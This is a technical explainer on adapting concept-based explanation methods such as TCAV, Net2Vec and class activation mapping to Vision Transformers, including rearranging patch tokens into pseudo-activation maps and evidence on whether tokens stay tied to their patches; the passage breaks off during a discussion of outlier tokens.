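# Concept-Based Explanation Methods for Vision Transformers: Pseudo-Activation Maps and Patch-Level Attribution

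## What do TCAV and Net2Vec measure in a convolutional network, and what changes in a Vision Transformer?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence that tries to describe how a trained model works in terms of concepts, which are properties or objects that a person can name and illustrate with example images, such as "striped", "wheel" or "car". Given a trained image classifier and a concept, these methods test whether the network's intermediate layers carry information about the concept and whether the network's predictions depend on it. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty such methods, treats Net2Vec and Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) as cornerstones of the field. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) introduced the first, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues,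 2017) introduced the second.

TCAV and Net2Vec date from when convolutional neural networks dominated computer vision. Many image models now use the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes a list of vectors, one per patch, from layer to layer. Both methods need some adaptation to work on this architecture because of what they measure in a convolutional network.

### Activation maps and the regions behind them

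Each layer of a convolutional neural network (CNN) slides a set of small filters over the output of the previous layer. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the filter responds strongly. A layer with C filters therefore outputs a block of size C × H × W (channels × height × width). *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa et al., 2020) describes an object detector whose convolutional part typically outputs 2,048 channels on a grid with 1/32 of the image's height and width, so a 224 × 224 image would become a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell of that grid has one value per channel, and together these form a vector of 2,048 numbers about one place in the image.

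Each cell in a convolutional feature map depends only on a bounded region of the image, its receptive field, because a 3 × 3 filter takes in just nine neighbouring cells of the layer below, and the same holds at each layer down to the pixels. In a deep network this region can be very wide, but localisation is better than its width suggests because pixels near the centre influence the cell most. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured this influence in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* as the derivative of a cell's value with respect to each input pixel. Influence falls off from the centre roughly like a Gaussian, since central pixels reach the cell along many paths through the network and outer pixels along few. With n layers stacked, the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to n, but the part with real influence grows only with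 √n. The proof assumes simplified networks, though experiments with nonlinear ones also gave near-Gaussian shapes. The architecture therefore links each cell to a region of the image, if a somewhat blurred one, and anyone who enlarges a 7 × 7 map and lays it over the photograph relies on that link.

### One filter, then many

The simplest hypothesis about how a network represents a concept is that a single filter detects it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this filter by filter in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, with many of the labels drawn pixel by pixel. For each filter, they ran all the images through the network and found the activation value that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and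 kept the pixels above that value. This makes the filter a crude segmenter, whose masks can be compared with the hand-drawn masks for every concept.

The yardstick for that comparison is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area of (predicted ∩ true) / area of (predicted ∪ true)

If a predicted region and a true region each cover 100 pixels and share 50 of them, the combined area is 150 and the IoU is one third. Bau and colleagues sum both areas over the whole dataset before dividing, and they count a filter as a detector for a concept when the result exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since a mask that covers the whole concept but is 25 times its size scores 0.04. But they report that other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks. To check the labels, they asked human raters about the filters that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early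 CNN, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptive, compared with 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

A second experiment tested whether single filters match concepts better than arbitrary directions in a layer's feature space, which has one axis per filter. Bau and colleagues rotated this space for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 filters with 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation destroys no information, since the rest of the network could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In that layer, then, the original axes match more concepts than randomly rotated ones do. The result does not show whether the same is true of the axes of a transformer's vectors.

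Special does not mean sufficient, however. A layer has a few hundred filters, and a network may need to encode far more concepts than that, so Fong and Vedaldi argued that at least some concepts must sit in combinations of filters. Net2Vec learns one weight per filter and predicts a mask from the weighted sum:

M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here Aₖ(x) is the activation map of filter k for image x, and Tₖ is the same 0.5% cut-off as in Network Dissection. The bracket 1[·] turns each map into ones and zeros, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A position belongs to the predicted concept region if the result exceeds one half, which happens when the weights of the filters active there add up to more than zero. The analyst leaves the network unchanged and trains only these weights, using images with segmentation masks for the concept. The loss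 counts concept pixels more heavily the rarer they are. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 reproduces the single-filter method.

Net2Vec applies the same weights at every position, which, as Schwalbe notes, makes it equivalent to a 1 × 1 convolution. It processes each cell separately and can locate a concept only because cells correspond to image regions. The learned weights form a concept vector, a direction in the layer's feature space that separates examples of the concept from everything else.

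On the 682 Broden concepts with segmentation masks, the learned combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first convolutional layer and for 75.7% in its fifth. This decline is unexpected because deeper layers usually represent objects better. Most of the failures involved concepts with only 10 to 100 training images, where the weights overfitted, or objects that filled less than 1% of the picture on average, which are hard to resolve on the coarse grid of a late layer. Grid size also affected differences between networks. The last stage of GoogLeNet, with a 7 × 7 grid, segmented concepts worse than the last convolutional layer of VGG16, with a 14 × 14 grid, while an earlier GoogLeNet layer at 14 × 14 did better than VGG16. Differences in IoU between architectures therefore partly reflect differences in grid size. This is equally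 true when one of the architectures is a transformer.

Few concepts needed all the filters in a layer. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) accordingly uses a 16-filter variant, Net2Vec-16, as one of its baselines. On individual images, the best single filter for "dog" or "train" often had an IoU of exactly zero, frequently because no activation passed the cut-off. Combining filters corrected this problem, which does not show up in the dataset-wide IoU.

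Fong and Vedaldi also trained a classification version, which averages each activation map over all positions, weights the averages, and predicts only whether the concept occurs somewhere in the image. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" among the segmentation vectors, but "muzzle" and "paw" among the classification vectors. The direction that represents "dog" in a layer therefore depends on the task the analyst sets.

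Net2Vec needs pixel-level masks and, as *CE-FAM* (2025) points out, another trained model for each additional concept. Because it is linear, a concept that the layer encodes nonlinearly will look absent. A larger limitation is that Net2Vec doesn't test whether later layers use the concept. It tests whether, in the wording of *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025), the latent space (the layer's feature space) encodes enough information about the concept. A high IoU shows that it does, and where in the image the information is, but even a network that passed its input on unchanged could in principle achieve one.

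### From presence to sensitivity

TCAV measures how a network uses a concept. The analyst collects a set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images, then runs both through the network up to a chosen layer. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, as few as 30 concept images were enough. For each image, the analyst flattens the layer's activations into one vector of width × height × channels numbers, then trains a linear classifier on these vectors to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat decision boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

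Next comes a derivative. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, h for the part of the network that turns those activations into the score of one class, and v for the CAV. The concept sensitivity is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move a small step along v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

In practice, people compute the second form, using backpropagation to get the gradient ∇h and then taking its dot product with v. If S(x) is positive for a photograph of a zebra, making the layer's features slightly more "striped" would raise the photograph's zebra score.

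One photograph says little about a class. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images with positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

If 80 out of 100 zebra photographs had positive sensitivity to stripes, the score would be 0.8. The score doesn't reflect the size of the sensitivity, so a class that is highly sensitive to a concept and one that is only slightly sensitive to it can both reach 1.0. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the size of S(x).

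A linear classifier finds a boundary even between two sets of random images, so any set of pictures yields a CAV and a score, whether or not they are meaningful. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from the null value of 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction that tightens the threshold because they test more than one hypothesis. They discard any concept that fails. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the test removed "dotted" despite its high score for the zebra class, while "striped" was the most important concept in every case that passed.

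Later work has examined how stable these numbers are. *α-TCAV* (2026) reports that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of training images N grows, but the variance of the TCAV score does not necessarily fall at the same rate. The score counts signs, so a small change in the vector can flip the sign for every image whose sensitivity is close to zero. Averaging scores over repeated training runs reduces the variance more reliably. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) divided a fixed set of 2,000 random images among s training runs and found that the variance of the average score fell as 1/s, so many small runs gave a more stable result than one large run on the same images.

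Kim and colleagues tested whether the TCAV score tracks what a network relies on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into each picture. For one network the word always matched the class, and for the others a random word replaced it with some probability. A network that relied on the captions would do badly on pictures without them, so accuracy on caption-free pictures served as an approximate ground truth. Every network relied mostly on the picture for cabs, while the balance for cucumbers shifted with the amount of caption noise. TCAV scores for the "picture" and "caption" concepts followed both patterns. This is decent evidence that the score tracks what a network relies on, though it comes from a small, artificial setting with two broad concepts.

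Sensitivity, as TCAV defines it, has two limits. It measures the effect of a tiny step along the concept vector, which may not predict the effect of removing the concept altogether. It also doesn't show where in the image the concept matters. The classifier takes the whole flattened layer as input, so the CAV has a separate weight for each filter at each position, and the dot product sums over all of them. Schwalbe observes that concepts are hard to localise from such image-level information, and that several later methods average over positions first to save memory, which discards location even earlier.

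Net2Vec measures whether a layer encodes a concept and in which cells, while TCAV measures whether a class score responds to movement along a concept vector in that layer. Neither result implies the other. For example, a driving model might encode "sky" with a high IoU without using it to make predictions.

### Locating the evidence for a prediction

Feature attribution adds the missing information about location. It scores each pixel, patch or token by how much it contributed to a chosen output, and the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the image. The most basic method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. TCAV also uses gradients, but it measures how sensitive the class score is to a concept direction rather than to a pixel. Class activation mapping (CAM) instead adds up a layer's activation maps using class-specific weights. *Class Activation Mapping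 in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) describes how CAM methods have expanded from using single low-resolution CNN layers to combining several layers and handling transformer tokens.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. A bright patch on a cat's head might stand for ears, fur or the outline of the head. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the widely used integrated gradients method, acknowledges that the method does not explain the interactions between features or the logic of the network. People also misread heatmaps. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people heatmaps from two of their networks trained on captioned images, and the participants correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when chance was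 50%.

How to tell a good heatmap from a bad one is a problem in its own right. One could compare it with a box that a person has drawn around the object, but Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explain why that misses the point. A network may recognise a car partly by the road, and a heatmap that faithfully highlights the road would lose marks for it. They proposed two tests that consult the model instead:

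- The deletion test removes pixels in order of decreasing importance, according to the heatmap, and records the class probability after each step. A good heatmap makes the probability collapse early, so a small area under the curve is better.
- The insertion test starts from an image with almost no detail and restores pixels in the same order. Here the probability should climb early, and a large area is better.

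Deletion and insertion scores both depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant grey for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred copy, because an oval region appearing on a blank canvas may itself look like a balloon. The edited images are unlike ordinary photographs, which is a reason for caution about every deletion or insertion score. IoU avoids this problem, but it measures agreement with human labels, not what drives the prediction.

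### What a Vision Transformer carries instead

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which changes as little as possible in an architecture from language processing. The model cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, then flattens each patch and maps it through a learned linear projection to an embedding, a vector of fixed length D. A 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three models, D is 768. The model adds a position embedding to each patch embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. It also adds a class token to the sequence, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch, which brings the total to 197 tokens. A patch token is the model's vector for one image patch at a given layer.

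The tokens then pass through a series of identical blocks, 12 of them in ViT-Base. Each block makes two updates to the matrix z, whose rows are the tokens:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

"Norm" rescales each token, and the MLP is a small two-layer network that treats every token separately. Only self-attention moves information between tokens. It computes three vectors from each token, a query, a key and a value, and compares each query with every key:

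A = softmax(q kᵀ / √Dₕ)

Row i of the matrix A holds positive weights that sum to one, and token i receives the average of all the values under those weights (Dₕ is the length of the query vectors). Several attention heads perform this operation in parallel. Each block adds its updates to the token's current value, and researchers often call this running total the residual stream. After the last block, a classifier makes its prediction from the class token alone. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens instead works about as well with a different learning rate.

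Some image transformers depart from this plan. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) confines attention to small windows that shift from one block to the next, and merges neighbouring patches between stages so that its grid sizes match those of a typical CNN. DETR, a detector from Carion and colleagues, flattens a CNN's activation map into a sequence and passes it through a transformer that outputs a set of boxes and labels.

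### A list, and tokens that mix

A convolutional layer outputs C × H × W numbers, where C is the number of channels and H and W are the height and width of the feature map. A ViT layer outputs N × d numbers, where N is the number of tokens and d is the embedding length (notation from Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025, *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*).

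The first obstacle is that a ViT layer outputs a list of N tokens. Net2Vec needs a grid to compare with a segmentation mask, so someone must put the patch tokens back in image order and decide what to do with the class token. TCAV flattens its layer anyway, so it can use the list as it stands. But flattening 197 tokens of 768 numbers each produces a vector of 151,296 entries, including 768 from the class token that correspond to no place in the image. An analyst could just as well use the class token alone, or an average of the tokens, and get a different concept vector. The model also has to learn the grid layout. According to Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the position embeddings initially contain no information about two-dimensional layout, but after training, nearby patches have similar ones. When they left out position embeddings entirely, so that the model received an unordered bag of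 patches, accuracy in a quick ImageNet test fell from 64.2% to 61.4%, so a ViT can evidently classify many images without position information.

Rearranging the tokens does not remove the second obstacle. In a CNN, a cell can reflect only what lies within its receptive field, which grows gradually with depth. Self-attention lets every token draw on every other within a single block, and in the models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues examined, some heads already attend to most of the image in the lowest layers. The token at the position of a car's wheel may therefore hold information from the windscreen or the road. A map that places a concept at that position shows where the model stores the information, which may not be where the concept appears in the image.

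## How are patch embeddings turned into pseudo-activation maps?

Pseudo-activation maps are made by putting a Vision Transformer's patch tokens back in their image positions, so that each embedding dimension acts as a filter's activation map. This is easy because the model originally made its list of tokens by flattening a grid. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade describe the conversion as the inverse of that flattening in an appendix to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*. They call the result "quasi-activations".

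### From 197 tokens to a 14 × 14 grid

ViT-B/16 is ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. For a 224 × 224 image, each of its blocks outputs 197 tokens of 768 numbers. The conversion has three steps:

1. Drop the class token, which leaves 196 × 768 numbers.
2. Cut the list into 14 rows of 14 tokens. The patches are in reading order, so, counting from zero, the patch in row r and column c is number 14r + c. Patch 100, for example, goes to row 7, column 2, and covers the pixels in rows 112–127 and columns 32–47.
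3. Move the embedding dimension to the front. The result is a block of 768 × 14 × 14, the same channels × height × width layout that a convolutional layer produces.

The third step has to swap the axes. Reshaping the 196 × 768 matrix directly into 768 × 14 × 14 gives the right shape and raises no error, but each "map" then contains 196 consecutive numbers from one or two tokens, so positions in the map don't correspond to positions in the image.

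Done properly, the conversion changes no values. *Token-Space Mask Prediction for Efficient Vision Transformer Segmentation* (2026), a paper on segmentation models, uses the same step and notes that it "introduces no new information". The conversion therefore can't make a token more local than it already was, and Mikriukov and colleagues claim only an approximate spatial alignment.

### Running Net2Vec on the grid

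With the grid in place, Net2Vec needs no special treatment for transformers. The concept vector v has one weight per embedding dimension, 768 in this case, and the score of a cell is its dot product with the cell's embedding z:

s = v · z = Σₖ vₖ zₖ

Mikriukov and colleagues enlarge the grid of scores to 100 × 100, resize the hand-drawn mask to match, and apply the sigmoid function. As in the original, pixels with values above 0.5 form the predicted region.

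For both CNNs and transformers, Mikriukov and colleagues weight the raw activation values, whereas Fong and Vedaldi's original method first turns each activation map into ones and zeros. Raw values suit tokens, whose entries can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, because a cut-off that keeps only the top 0.5% would treat a large negative value the same as zero. The formula has no constant term, so a cell counts as part of the concept exactly when its score is above zero, which means its embedding makes an angle of less than 90° with the concept vector.

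A toy example with two embedding dimensions shows the whole calculation. Take an image of four patches in a 2 × 2 grid and the concept vector (2, −1):

| Patch | Position | Embedding | Score | In predicted mask? | In true mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left | (1, 0) | 2 | yes | yes |
| 2 | top right | (0, 1) | −1 | no | no |
| 3 | bottom left | (2, 1) | 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | bottom right | (−1, 1) | −3 | no | yes |

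The predicted region is the left column. It shares two patches with the true region, and the two regions together cover three, so the IoU is 2/3. No other concept vector would reproduce the true mask, because patch 2's embedding lies on the line between those of patches 3 and 4. Any linear rule that includes patches 3 and 4 must also include patch 2.

### The loss, and a missing minus sign

To find v, the analyst minimises a loss that compares the sigmoid output σ at each pixel with the true label c, which is 1 inside the concept and 0 outside:

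L = −(1/hw) Σ [ α σ c + (1 − α)(1 − σ)(1 − c) ]

The sum runs over all h × w pixels, and α is the share of the image that the concept does not cover. If the concept fills 10% of the image, each concept pixel has a weight of 0.9 and each background pixel 0.1, so the two groups have equal total weight. Without this weighting, a vector that marked no pixels as the concept would classify 90% of them correctly. Fong and Vedaldi compute α from the concept's average size in the training set, while Mikriukov and colleagues compute it for each image.

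The formula in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* is missing its leading minus sign. This must be a misprint, because the vector is chosen to minimise the formula, yet the bracket grows as the prediction improves, and Fong and Vedaldi print the minus sign. In the toy example, with each patch treated as one pixel, the bracket averages 0.255 for the vector (2, −1) and 0.120 for its opposite, (−2, 1), so minimising the printed formula would favour the vector that points away from the concept.

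A higher IoU can also come with a worse loss. The vector (1, 2) gives all four patches a positive score, which raises the IoU to 3/4 because the concept covers three of the four patches. But the correct loss worsens from −0.255 to −0.175, because the single background patch has as much weight as the three concept patches together.

Both papers relate this loss to binary cross-entropy, but it contains no logarithms. For a concept pixel, the loss therefore changes with the score at a rate proportional to σ(1 − σ). This is 0.25 at a score of zero but only 0.045 at patch 4's score of −3, so a badly misjudged pixel hardly changes the vector during training. With true cross-entropy, the factor would be 1 − σ, or 0.95 for patch 4. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is not convex and suggest cross-entropy or Dice loss, another overlap measure, for future work.

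For now, they start training with every weight at zero, which puts each pixel at σ = ½, where the loss responds most strongly. They tested this by fitting a separate concept vector to each of 950 images and counting how often the fit ended with an IoU of zero. In the fourth encoder layer of DETR, 96.6% of fits failed in this way when all weights started at one, compared with 1.2% when they started at zero. A low score on a pseudo-activation map may therefore reflect a failed fit rather than a missing concept.

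### Which layer, and which vectors within it

Unlike most CNNs, a ViT keeps the same 14 × 14 grid in every block, so an analyst can choose any depth without losing resolution. Mikriukov and colleagues tested every second block of ViT-B/16 and used the fourth, eighth and twelfth for comparisons with other methods. *ConEx* (2026) averages the patch embeddings that overlap an image segment, taking them from an intermediate layer to balance spatial detail against abstraction.

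The last block is an awkward choice if the model predicts from the class token, because the patch tokens it outputs don't affect the prediction. They may still hold information about a concept, but classification training doesn't directly encourage this. In Mikriukov and colleagues' test, failed fits rose from 1.2% in the second block to 10.2% in the twelfth. Patch tokens taken one block earlier still affect the prediction. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) uses a 14 × 14 × 768 grid from this point in ViT-B/16 and then runs the remaining block, though the resulting concept maps were only weakly localised.

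Within a block, the queries, keys, values, tokens after attention and tokens after the MLP all have one vector per token, so any of them could be arranged on the grid. Mikriukov and colleagues say they use the output of the block's last MLP layer, but the layers they list are whole encoder blocks, whose output also includes the running total from earlier blocks. Anyone repeating the analysis should record which of the two outputs they use.

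Kaltampanidis, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2025), in *Which Direction to Choose?*, compared all five sets in the last block of two models trained without labels: DINO, which learns to give matching outputs for different views of an image, and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to reconstruct hidden patches. For each Broden concept except colours, they trained a linear classifier to tell whether a patch shows it. Keys scored best overall, with a balanced accuracy of 0.721 in both models, where chance is 0.5.

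In DINO, the keys beat the values by only 0.001. In MAE, the tokens after the MLP had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and beat the keys on objects, scenes and textures. The two models also differ in size and patch size, and Kaltampanidis and colleagues tested only the last block, so their result is weak evidence about the middle layers of a ViT trained on labelled images. Keys are also less suited to explanation because they affect the model only by changing how much attention each token receives, and a concept vector learned from keys does not apply to the tokens themselves.

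Normalisation matters too, perhaps more than the choice between keys and values. When Kaltampanidis and colleagues classified whole images from DINO's class token, taken just before the last MLP, layer normalisation raised accuracy from 0.714 to 0.940. That experiment did not involve patch tokens, but it shows how much a linear method can depend on an easily overlooked rescaling step. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) applies a model's final normalisation to the patch tokens before passing them to the classification head, since the head normally receives normalised class tokens.

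### Swin's shrinking grid and DETR's object queries

Swin Transformer has no class token to drop, but its grid size changes between stages. The smallest version, Swin-T, uses 4 × 4 pixel patches, so a 224 × 224 image starts as a 56 × 56 grid with 96 channels. Patch merging then reduces the grid to 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7, with 192, 384 and 768 channels. Each stage needs its own concept vector, and comparisons between stages mix the effects of depth and resolution.

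Mikriukov and colleagues had trouble with Swin's shallow layers, where 47.6% of fits failed in the second stage. They suggest that the attention windows cause the failures, because parts of one object can fall into different windows that have not yet exchanged information. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, and much of the problem seems to have been in the fitting. With the same model and windows, comparing masks at 200 × 200 instead of 100 × 100 reduced failures in that layer to 7.8% and raised the mean IoU from 0.35 to 0.60.

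DETR's encoder output is easy to convert into a pseudo-activation map because unflattening it restores the spatial grid of the preceding CNN, with 256 channels instead of 2,048.

The decoder's tokens, by contrast, are object queries, learned vectors that collect information from the encoder and each produce one candidate box and label. DETR normally uses 100 of them. Arranging them in a 10 × 10 array would not give a meaningful concept map, because neighbours in the array would have no spatial relation to each other. Mikriukov and colleagues leave the decoder out and point to its cross-attention weights instead. For each query, these weights form a map with one value per encoder cell, but the map shows where the query draws information from, not which concept is there.

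### What 16-pixel cells can resolve

A 14 × 14 grid is coarse for small objects. If a concept fills an 8 × 8 pixel square inside one 16 × 16 patch and the mask can include only whole patches, the best possible IoU is 64/256, or 0.25. Enlarging the score grid smoothly eases this limit because the mask boundary can then pass through a patch. However, the boundary's position is interpolated from neighbouring scores, not based on finer information in the tokens.

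The alternative is to downsample the labels to the patch grid. *The Explainability Illusion* counts a token as part of an object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the object's mask. This rule is sensible for large objects, but it can leave small ones with no labelled tokens. A 22 × 22 square centred on the corner where four patches meet covers 121 of the 256 pixels in each, or 47%, so none of the four tokens gets the label. An object of that size fills about 1% of a 224 × 224 image.

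Label resolution also accounts for some of the failures in Mikriukov and colleagues' experiments on MS COCO, whose photographs contain many small objects. At 50 × 50, some masks lost all their concept pixels, which guarantees an IoU of zero. In ViT's last block, the failure rate was 15.6% at that resolution, 10.2% at 100 × 100 and 4.2% at 200 × 200. They chose 100 × 100 because 200 × 200 takes four times as much computation. Finer masks preserve small labels, but the model still has only 196 patch tokens. Getting more tokens requires smaller patches or a larger input image. With 8-pixel patches, there are 784 tokens, and self-attention compares 16 times as many pairs.

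### Class activation mapping on the same grid

Like Net2Vec, class activation mapping (CAM) can use the rearranged tokens. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) explains that CAM carries over directly to transformers that average their patch tokens and pass the result to a linear classifier. In these models, the class score is the average of one contribution per cell, apart from a constant, and the heatmap shows those contributions. The score can't be broken down this way in a model that predicts from the class token. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) drops the class token of ViT-B/16 and reshapes the remaining patch tokens into a 14 × 14 grid to run several attribution methods, but omits the original CAM because it has no direct extension.

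In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) attach words to heatmaps. For each channel, they collect the images with the highest and lowest average activation and find the direction that best separates the two groups in the embedding space of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They add up these directions, each weighted by its channel's activation and CAM weight, and look for a few words whose CLIP embeddings approximate the sum. To extend the method to transformers, they treat all tokens except the class token as an H × W grid.

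The only evidence they give for this extension is example images from a Swin model. Swin has no class token and already keeps its tokens in a grid, so the examples are a weak test for an ordinary ViT. Zhao and colleagues also report that the channel weights can be less stable in some transformers, which they attribute to token mixing and to attention reweighting the tokens.

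## Does a patch token still describe its own patch?

A pseudo-activation map places each token at the patch it came from, which makes sense only if the token still mostly describes that patch several blocks later. The evidence suggests that most tokens in the early and middle blocks do. The assumption is weaker in the last block and in models that average their patch tokens to make a prediction. It fails for a small group of tokens, mostly in plain background regions, that lose much of their local content.

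### What ties a token to its patch

The residual connection adds each block's output to the running total, so the token for patch i after L blocks is a sum:

zᵢ(L) = E·xᵢ + pᵢ + Σₗ [ aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l) ]

Here xᵢ is the patch's pixels, E is the linear projection, pᵢ is the position embedding, and aᵢ(l) and mᵢ(l) are what attention and the MLP add in block l. The first two terms depend only on patch i, and the residual connection carries them through the whole network, but later updates can cancel them or become so large that the first two terms hardly matter. Information from other patches enters through the attention term, and the MLP then processes the mixture.

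The model adds the position embedding only once, at the input, so the embedding depends on the residual connection to reach later layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried learning separate position embeddings for every layer, and accuracy barely changed (64.0%, against 64.2% with a single addition). Adding the embedding once is evidently enough for classification. This is weak evidence about localisation, though, because the model lost little accuracy even without any position embeddings.

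Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, computed effective receptive fields for ViTs using the gradient measure that Luo and colleagues had applied to CNNs. The fields became global about halfway through the network but kept a strong peak at the token's own patch. This peak was much weaker when they measured the output of attention before the residual connection added the old token back. Much of a token's locality therefore comes from the residual connection.

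They also compared the length of the vector that the residual connection carries past each sublayer with the length of the vector the sublayer adds. For patch tokens, the additions were relatively large in the first half of the network, while the carried-over vector dominated in the second half. The class token showed the opposite pattern. Patch tokens therefore seem to change most in the early blocks, which somewhat weakens the case for the common advice to use an early layer because its tokens are "still local".

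*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) uses a simplified model to show how strongly attention can pull patch tokens towards the class token. The model has no MLPs or normalisation, and the class token keeps a fixed direction. If every patch gives the class token at least a share ε of its attention, each block multiplies the largest relative difference between a patch token and the class token by at most 1 − ε/2. After 12 blocks, at most 54% of the difference would remain with ε = 0.1, and at most 7% with ε = 0.4. Real networks can avoid this in many ways, but a residual connection alone doesn't guarantee that tokens stay distinct.

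### Comparing final tokens with input patches

For a direct test, Raghu and colleagues took the token at one position in the final block and recorded how similar it made each pair of images in a large sample. They then made the same kind of table from the raw pixels at each patch position. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two such tables, K and L, and after centring them it amounts to a cosine similarity:

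CKA(K, L) = ⟨K′, L′⟩ / (‖K′‖ · ‖L′‖)

A token that still describes its own patch should score highest against the pixels at its own position. In ViTs that predict from the class token, tokens from the interior of the image did, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. The final cells of a ResNet, a common type of CNN, were much less specific, with similar scores across a broad area. This test ranks positions but doesn't measure how much of a token's information comes from its own patch, so a token could pass and still contain a great deal of information from other patches.

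Localisation became significantly weaker when Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT to average its patch tokens instead of using a class token. A likely reason is that averaging makes every final token contribute to the class score, so training pushes each one to carry class information. Training does not push the final patch tokens of a class-token model in this way. This complicates class activation mapping, which carries over directly to models that average their patch tokens, because the cells in those models are less tied to their patches.

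Raghu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on individual tokens of ViT-B/32, using ten labelled images per ImageNet class. In the late layers of the model that averages its tokens, a single token did about as well as all the tokens pooled together, which suggests that each token held similar information about the whole image. Individual patch tokens did poorly in the model that uses a class token.

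Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, reached a different conclusion about the last layer. They plotted the activations of single neurons in the wide hidden layer of each MLP in ViT-B/16, with one value per patch. These maps highlighted meaningful regions even in deep layers. One neuron in layer 5 responded to almost every gravel patch in a photograph but not to the lizard standing on the gravel. In the last layer, the maps became nearly uniform, including the map for a neuron that responds to shopping carts.

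They backed this up with two experiments on ImageNet, where the unmodified model was 84.20% accurate:

- They applied the model's classification head, trained only on the class token, to one patch token at a time. Accuracy averaged 75.75% over the positions, and the best position reached 80.16%.
- They kept the class token out of the first 11 blocks, then inserted a fixed value for it in the twelfth. The model still reached 78.61%, so the patch tokens must carry most of the evidence for the class up to the last block, where the class token can collect it in one step.

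Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the last layer acts as a learned form of average pooling and leaves roughly the same information in every token. The second claim seems too strong, because a token can contain both the class of the image and a trace of its own patch, and the classification head would only detect the class. This explains the disagreement with the CKA result, but not the poor accuracy of single tokens in Raghu and colleagues' class-token model. The two teams used different patch sizes, training data and classifiers, and neither set of results shows which difference matters. Both sets of results are a reason to avoid using the last block for a concept map.

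*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined all layers of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, the successor to DINO. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a layer's vectors into many rarely active features, and people then labelled 6,600 of those features. Some early features were so local that one detector for L-shaped corners responded when the corner fitted inside a patch, but not when the patch grid cut through it. Features that respond to position were tied to particular rows, columns or patches in early layers and became more diffuse with depth.

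Deeper features drew on more context, which can help. One of them responded to the foreheads of many different animals, and a 16-pixel square of brown fur is hard to identify as a forehead without its surroundings. A concept map needs tokens that describe what is at their own position, which often requires information from other patches. The map becomes misleading when a token instead describes something elsewhere in the image.

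### Outlier tokens in plain backgrounds

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet et al. (2023) found a group of tokens that no longer describe their own patch well. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had an output norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, and these outliers were roughly ten times as long as the rest. They began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They usually appeared where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, as in a plain background.

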